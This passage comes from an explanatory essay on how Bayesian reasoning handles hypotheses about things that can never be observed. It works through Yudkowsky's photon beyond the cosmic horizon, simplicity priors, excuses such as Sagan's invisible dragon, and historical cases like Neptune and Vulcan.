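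Poor evidence is also a reason to suspect that an estimate is too high. Suppose a thousand schemes each have a one in a million chance of success, but honest estimates of that chance range from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The schemes with the highest estimates will attract the most enthusiastic promoters, so donors will mostly hear about those. A donor who accepts an estimate of one in a thousand will overestimate the scheme's value a thousandfold.

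## How should one reason about what can never be observed?

Nobody can gather better evidence about something beyond all possible contact. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a photon, a particle of light, that he sends into one of the great voids between clusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can ever affect anyone on Earth. Yudkowsky asks whether he should believe that the photon disappears at that moment, and he thinks the idea is silly.

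*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains where such limits lie. It measures distances by where galaxies are today, so that the expansion of space doesn't change the figures. Light leaving Earth now can reach only galaxies within 16.5 billion light years, which are fewer than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe. A reply would have to cover the same distance again, so it could come only from galaxies within 8.25 billion light years. That is half the radius and therefore an eighth of the volume. If galaxies are spread evenly, seven in eight of those we could still signal are too far away for us to learn that the signal arrived.

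The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) adds that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed this horizon. We see their old light, but we will never see them as they are today. According to *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons*, a universe that expands forever has such a horizon only if it has a cosmological constant, the term that drives the accelerating expansion in the standard theory.

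### Extra laws and extra galaxies

If photons vanished once they were beyond our reach, physics would need an additional law to describe this. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes two kinds of belief in unobservable things. A photon that continues to exist is an implied invisible because it follows from well-tested general laws. A photon that a monster eats on the way is an additional invisible, which we must assume on top of those laws. A photon that hits a speck of dust is also an additional invisible if we have no reason to think the dust was there.

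On this account, nobody needs a separate opinion about the photon. If a law L and the known facts of the launch imply that the photon continues, the probability that it continues is at least the probability of L. It may be higher, because rival laws can imply the same thing. A physicist who assigns a probability of 0.6 to the standard cosmology and 0.35 to rivals in which light also keeps going should assign at least 0.95 to the photon continuing.

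A prior based on description length assigns a lower probability to a theory with the extra law because the law makes the program longer. Extra galaxies don't lower the probability, since the same equations cover them all and simulating them takes only more memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of things it assumes. Another billion ordinary galaxies need not make a theory less elegant or less parsimonious.

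Yudkowsky argues against penalizing hypotheses for the memory they require, pointing out that the known universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought. A version of Occam's razor that penalized every increase in size would have been wrong each time. But this is weaker evidence against a small memory penalty, which one of his readers suggests. If the penalty were one bit for each doubling of memory, a universe with a hundred billion galaxies would start only about 37 bits behind a universe with one, and astronomers could soon gather enough evidence to overcome that.

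Even that small penalty for size could change the conclusion about the photon. A law that deleted everything beyond our reach would save memory. If the universe is a million times larger than the part the law keeps, the penalty falls by about 20 bits, which might offset the bits needed to specify the law. Ord reports strong evidence that the whole universe is much larger than the regions he describes, and it may be infinite. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on there being no penalty for size, or almost none.

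### A million to one

Suppose the plain law takes 100 bits to describe, and a version with an exception for photons beyond our reach takes 120. The second version starts 2²⁰, or about a million, times less probable. Suppose also that a false law takes only 90 bits, but experiments favour the plain law over it by 50 bits.

| Law | Length in bits | Prior, with the plain law at 1 | Likelihood, with the plain law at 1 | Posterior, with the plain law at 1 |
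|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain law | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Law with the exception | 120 | About one in a million | 1 | About one in a million |
| False law | 90 | 1,024 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | About one in a trillion |

The law with the exception differs from the plain law only in what nobody can observe, so both have the same likelihood on any data people could collect. By the equal-likelihood result, the ratio of their probabilities never changes. But the experiments make the law with the exception more probable, because it gains on the false law by the same factor as the plain law does. If these are the only three laws, its probability rises from about one in a billion to about one in a million. Yudkowsky says that people should give additional invisibles their "unaltered prior probability", which is best read as a claim about their odds against the plain law.

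*The Strong Occam's Razor*, a blog post about such rivals, mentions an argument that seems to need no simplicity prior. "Odin created physics as we know it" adds a premise to physics as we know it, and a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. The argument is correct but proves little, since it would hold even if Odin's existence had a probability of 90% given physics. It also doesn't apply to the vanishing photon. A law with an exception contradicts the plain law instead of adding to it, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

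Leuenberger's *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) claims to justify the prior by giving complicated models the same weight as simple ones. Leuenberger argues that the predictions complicated models favour most agree with those of the simplest models. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) describes a way of counting that shows how this can happen. Of all strings of 1,000 bits, 2⁹⁰⁰ begin with the plain law's 100-bit program, and 2⁸⁸⁰ begin with the 120-bit program for the law with the exception. If the computer ignores whatever follows a complete program, 1,048,576 times as many strings produce the plain law. The count is correct, but giving every string equal weight is another use of the principle of indifference, and a different programming language would change the lengths.

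Schwarz, in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, tries instead to justify priors by whether they lead to the truth. The priors that led most directly there would give every true statement a probability of one, but nobody would call a person irrational for lacking them. So he suggests that good priors give high probability only to what couldn't easily have turned out otherwise. But to explain what "easily" means, he ends up relying on the priors he already has. He calls this a peculiar position and says he would be happy to do better. Experience can at least correct a bad prior about visible things, but not one about the photon.

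### Adding up the exceptions

Even if the odds are a million to one against each particular exception, the probability of there being some exception can be higher. The photon could vanish at the horizon, split in two a year later, or turn back on reaching a certain galaxy. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't add up the probabilities of these exceptions, and the total depends heavily on how many there are.

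| Exceptions | Combined weight, with the plain law at 1 |
|---|---|
| One that takes 20 extra bits | 0.00000095 |
| One of each length from 20 extra bits up | 0.0000019 |
| A thousand that each take 20 extra bits | 0.00095 |
| A million that each take 20 extra bits | 0.95 |

In the last case, a reasoner could be almost certain that each exception was false and still give the plain law a probability of only 51%. A description-length prior allows this. Suppose we write every theory in binary as the plain law followed by an addendum, where the single digit 0 means "no exceptions" and all other addenda begin with 1. There are 1,048,576 addenda of 21 digits that begin with 1, and each makes the theory 20 bits longer than the plain law. Together they can have as much weight as "no exceptions".

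Hutter showed that Solomonoff's prior gives a limited total probability to exceptions in an observable sequence. Suppose the sequence so far is n ones, one for each day the sun has risen. The prior gives a zero at the next place a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. This covers every program that prints n ones and then a zero, whatever it does afterwards, so the long programs do not outweigh the short ones. For most n the probability is no more than about 1/n. It is higher for numbers with short descriptions, so disaster is more probable on day 2²⁰ than on an ordinary day near it. The sum over all days is still finite, and each normal sunrise rules out the programs that predicted an exception that day.

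Exceptions beyond the horizon never drop out in this way, so their combined weight relative to the plain law stays the same however many experiments physicists do. Hutter's "about" also allows for a constant factor that depends on the programming language. He would accept a constant of a hundred bits as reasonable, far more than the 20 bits at issue here. So his result doesn't guarantee that the odds remain a million to one after the addition.

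It helps to ask what would trigger an exception to the laws of physics. Some exceptions would occur whether or not anyone could see them, and physicists have had many chances to notice those. For example, telescopes receive light that has travelled for more than 13 billion years, so photons don't all vanish after ten billion years. They might vanish after twenty billion, but later astronomers could check that. If the laws failed at random places, the part of the universe we can see would be a fair sample, and failures there seem to be very rare at most.

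The remaining hypotheses include exceptions that occur only where we could never observe them. These hypotheses must include a rule for the limits of what we can observe, which makes them longer. It is reasonable to think their total weight is small, but this is a judgment about which rules are natural, and no theorem or experiment establishes it.

### The cost of saying where we are

Several of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had underestimated the complexity of large universes. One wrote that a computer simulating a region of space needs the positions of its particles as well as the physical laws, and that those positions are just as much a part of the program. Yudkowsky accepts this if the predictions depend on the exact starting positions. But a simple starting state can develop into a complicated universe, and then the program doesn't have to list where everything ends up.

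A complete theory of everything must also specify where the observer is. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) estimates how many bits this takes. If about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes three more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes another 33. The total of 111 bits lowers the theory's prior odds by a factor of 2¹¹¹, but the theory can make this up by correctly predicting 111 binary observations that a rival treats as coin tosses. Hutter concludes that the extra bits are very few compared with what modern astronomy gains in predictive power.

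The same accounting rules out some theories that look extremely simple. A short program can write all the whole numbers in binary in one endless string. Every finite pattern occurs somewhere in it, including a complete description of our universe. But a pattern of n digits generally first appears about 2ⁿ places along the string, and writing down that position takes about n bits. Locating our universe in the string would therefore take about as many bits as describing it from scratch. Hutter judges a theory by its length plus the number of bits needed to specify the observer's location, and the string does very badly on that measure.

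Location also affects the case of the photon, in a way that is less favorable to Yudkowsky. A law that deletes whatever leaves the Earth's reach has to specify the Earth. Doing this separately seems to take 78 bits, which would make the law about 3 × 10²³ times less probable. But a complete theory already includes the information needed to locate its observer. If the law could reuse this information, it would need only a short extra clause.

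Hutter's method prevents the reuse. One program generates the universe, and a second reads the observer's experiences off the result. The first program has no access to the second, so it would have to specify the Earth's location again, which would make it longer. This separation reflects the assumption that the universe runs the same way whoever is watching. The assumption is sensible, but someone who believed in vanishing photons would reject it.

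### Is anything at stake?

One reader told Yudkowsky that he would expect exactly the same experiences if nothing existed outside his reach, so he saw no point in arguing. Another said that existence is a relation between things, and that the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once it can no longer interact with him. Both views are versions of verificationism, which holds that a claim has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it.

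Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship travelling at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster, where its passengers will found a colony. By the time they arrive, the expansion of space will prevent any message from getting back. He asks whether the colony is worth founding for the sake of the people who will live there, or whether the ship will stop existing on the way.

Suppose the colony would give a million people good lives, while the same resources could give equally good lives to 600,000 people on Earth. If the ship carries on as physics implies, we should launch it. Someone who thinks that theories with the same observable predictions deserve equal probability will give the ship only an even chance of surviving, so they will expect 500,000 good lives from the launch and keep the resources on Earth. This disagreement affects whether people launch the ship, so its later fate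 matters to their decision even though nobody on Earth can check it.

*The Strong Occam's Razor* uses a nastier example, in which someone can seal a person in a box, have them tortured for fifty years, and send the box beyond all contact. Perhaps the laws of physics contain an exception that makes the victim vanish as soon as the box closes. Anyone who finds little comfort in that possibility seems to believe it is improbable. But the post admits that this argument uses morality to reach a conclusion about facts. Both examples are good evidence that the question means something to us, but they aren't evidence about the answer, because caring about the colonists doesn't make them any more likely to exist.

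If the people who send the ship valued only the launch, as a verificationist could say, they would have no reason to pack supplies for the years after contact ends. The relational view of existence also has an odd consequence, since the colonists would have to say that the Earth had stopped existing relative to them while everyone on Earth carried on as usual.

*The Devil Made Me Write This Post* takes a more relaxed view, and compares theories that make the same predictions to one angle written in degrees and in radians. It also describes a detective called Alice, who has three equally likely murder suspects when a fire kills them all and destroys the evidence. The paper sensibly advises Alice to stay undecided for ever. But her case counts against the comparison with angles, because "Bob did it" and "Carol did it" describe different events, even if nobody can ever find out which is true.

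A reader of *The Strong Occam's Razor* offers a better way to decide when two theories count as one hypothesis. Two theories are formally equivalent if one can prove that they agree about every possible situation, as with two definitions of the real numbers. They should then share one weight as a single hypothesis. Theories that agree about every observation but disagree about what exists each need their own weight. The plain law and the law with the exception are an example, because they disagree about the photon.

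Van Fraassen, whose square example appeared in the discussion of indifference, defends a subtler form of caution called constructive empiricism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), he holds that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". Roughly, a theory is empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things and events are true. A scientist can therefore use a theory about electrons without believing in electrons. The view has won few supporters but remains highly influential.

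A theory is at least as likely to be empirically adequate, which is all van Fraassen would have us believe, as it is to be true, because every true theory is empirically adequate. The difference between the two probabilities is the total probability of all the ways the theory could be false without affecting anything observable. If the exceptions in the earlier table have a combined weight of 0.95 against the plain law's 1, the plain law can be almost certain to be adequate but only 51% likely to be true. If their combined weight is 0.001, believing only that the law is adequate is almost no safer than believing it is true.

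His view is also less sceptical about distant things than it may sound. He counts something as observable if people could see it from the right position, as astronauts could see the moons of Jupiter from close by. A colony beyond the horizon is observable in this sense, so he need not doubt it. A single photon is a harder case, because people normally detect one only with instruments.

*Expanding the Empirical Realm* objects that the boundary between the observable and the unobservable can move. For van Fraassen, "observable" means observable by our community, so an entity could become observable without changing, because our powers had improved. He can reply that what we should believe often depends on what we are able to find out. But a Bayesian will want to know what evidence people gained when the boundary moved. If an instrument had already given them the same information, it is hard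 to see why the weight they give to hypotheses about the entity should change.

### Excuses

Physics puts the photon out of reach, but other hypotheses are out of reach because somebody keeps changing them. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Belief* retells Carl Sagan's parable of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for breathing, and he says it is inaudible. They suggest measuring the carbon dioxide in the air, and he says the dragon doesn't breathe. Finally, they want to throw flour to reveal its outline, and he says flour passes through it.

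Suppose each excuse makes the story a hundred times less probable in advance, and that without the relevant excuse, each test would miss a dragon one time in a thousand. The visitors run all four tests and find nothing.

| Excuses | Prior, with an ordinary dragon at 1 | Likelihood of four empty tests | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| Invisible | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Also inaudible | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
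| Also doesn't breathe | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Also permeable to flour | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 10⁻⁸ |

Each excuse raises the likelihood of the man's dragon hypothesis a thousandfold and lowers its prior only a hundredfold, so the hypothesis is about ten times more probable with the excuse than without it. But an empty garage also makes the four results certain, without any excuses. Even after adding up all sixteen possible combinations of the four excuses, someone who began with even odds on a dragon should end at about 70 million to one against.

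Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the parable. The man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so part of his mind must already expect an ordinary garage. That may be true of the man, but the calculation applies equally to a sincere believer.

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, treats excuses as auxiliary hypotheses, the additional assumptions that connect a theory to observations. Let h be the main hypothesis and a an auxiliary one, and suppose that the data d rule out only the combination of the two. The part of h that survives has probability P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)]. Dividing this by everything that survives gives a formula that Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

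P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)].

Astronomers faced a problem of this kind after the discovery of Uranus in 1781, because the planet did not move quite as Newton's theory implied. Suppose an astronomer had given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 before learning of the discrepancy. If the astronomer had given a probability of 0.5 to the assumption that every large body pulling on Uranus had been allowed for, the theory's probability should have fallen only to 0.82. If the astronomer had given that assumption a probability of 0.99, the theory's probability should have fallen to 0.08. How much a failed prediction counts against a theory therefore depends on how plausible it already was that some other assumption was wrong, and a person can keep a well-supported theory after a failed prediction without being stubborn.

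In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that an unknown planet could explain the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. The explanation was good even before anyone saw the planet. Astronomers already knew that planets existed, so another one needed no new law. Only about seven numbers are needed to describe a planet's mass and orbit, and these accounted for decades of measurements. Observers could also use the calculation to decide where to look.

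Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and inferred a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Vulcan was probably a reasonable guess at first, especially after the success with Neptune, but reasonable guesses can be false, so it matters whether they lead to further tests.

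When an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley seemed to contradict the theory that light travels through a medium called the ether, the physicists George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz defended the theory with a weaker excuse. They proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to keep the experiment from detecting it. Karl Popper complained that this merely restored agreement between theory and experiment. Gershman has no separate penalty for such "ad hoc" hypotheses. In his account, an ad hoc hypothesis is just one with a low prior and a high likelihood.

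He also considers the worry that people can keep inventing excuses forever. He answers that a new excuse matters only if it has an appreciable probability. That isn't quite enough, because the probabilities of many negligible excuses could add up to an appreciable total. But his formula already accounts for this, because the term 1 − P(a | h) is the total probability of all the alternatives to a. Inventing another excuse doesn't increase it unless the earlier estimate was too low.

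The formula also favors excuses by assuming that the data were certain to occur if a is false. An unspecified missing planet could have disturbed Uranus in countless ways, so the observed irregularities were unlikely even if such a planet existed. Specifying the right planet raises their likelihood but lowers the prior. Hutter makes a similar point about theories built to fit the evidence, such as a hypothesis that predicts exactly the coin tosses already seen. If the tosses have no pattern, storing them in the hypothesis takes about as many bits as it gains over the fair-coin hypothesis by fitting them.

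Some hypotheses are constructed so that no evidence can count against them. *The Devil Made Me Write This Post* discusses the idea that Satan buried fake dinosaur bones to mislead people. If he put them exactly where real dinosaurs would have left them, no excavation can distinguish the two theories. The post recommends asking why it was Satan and not Loki or aliens, since the bones are no more evidence for one than for the others. This is a good objection to blaming Satan in particular, but it does less to support the theory that the dinosaurs were real. That theory competes with the hypothesis that somebody planted the bones, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities for every possible culprit. A thousand culprits with a probability of one in a billion each would add up to one in a million.

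A stronger objection is that most deceivers would have had no reason to imitate extinct animals in such detail. To predict the fossils as well as palaeontology does, the theory has to include the assumption that Satan worked out what dinosaurs would have left behind and copied it, so it contains all of palaeontology plus a deceiver. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes fun of such theories with "Angel General Relativity", in which tiny invisible angels push every particle just as Einstein's equations require. This theory fits all the evidence for general relativity, but only because it copies Einstein's equations.

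Human forgers are different because we know they exist and sometimes plant bones. A museum that suspects a forgery can look for tool marks or date the bone. The dinosaurs themselves are as unobservable as the photon, since nobody can visit the past. We believe in them because the fossils and well-tested laws of biology and geology imply that they lived.

### A procedure

The following steps apply to any hypothesis about something that nobody can observe.

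1. Test the general law wherever possible, especially where its rivals predict something different. The law's success in visible cases is the only evidence that will ever bear on the invisible ones.
2. Accept what the law implies. Give each implication at least the probability of the law and the facts it depends on, and add the weight of any rival laws that imply it too.
3. Leave each addition at its prior odds against the plain law. Surviving tests that could not have detected it is no reason to raise those odds, and being untestable is no reason to reduce them to zero. If someone later finds a way to test the addition, update in the usual way.
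4. Sum over the variants. For a practical question, add up all the additions that would change the answer, and compare the total with the ordinary risks.

The first two steps support the belief that the colony ship will keep going after contact ends, unless something ordinary stops it, such as engine failure or disease. Engineers can estimate those risks. Suppose they put the total risk at 30%. The launch would then give 700,000 people good lives on average, compared with 600,000 if the resources stay on Earth.

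In the third step, each way for the ship to vanish beyond the horizon keeps its small prior, and in the fourth, the planners add these priors together. A total of one in a thousand would reduce the expected number of good lives by only 700. The launch remains the better choice unless the total is more than one in seven. Unverifiable threats with vast stakes are harder to handle, because even a tiny total can determine the best choice. Yudkowsky concedes that such cases break his rule in theory, though he can't think of one in practice.
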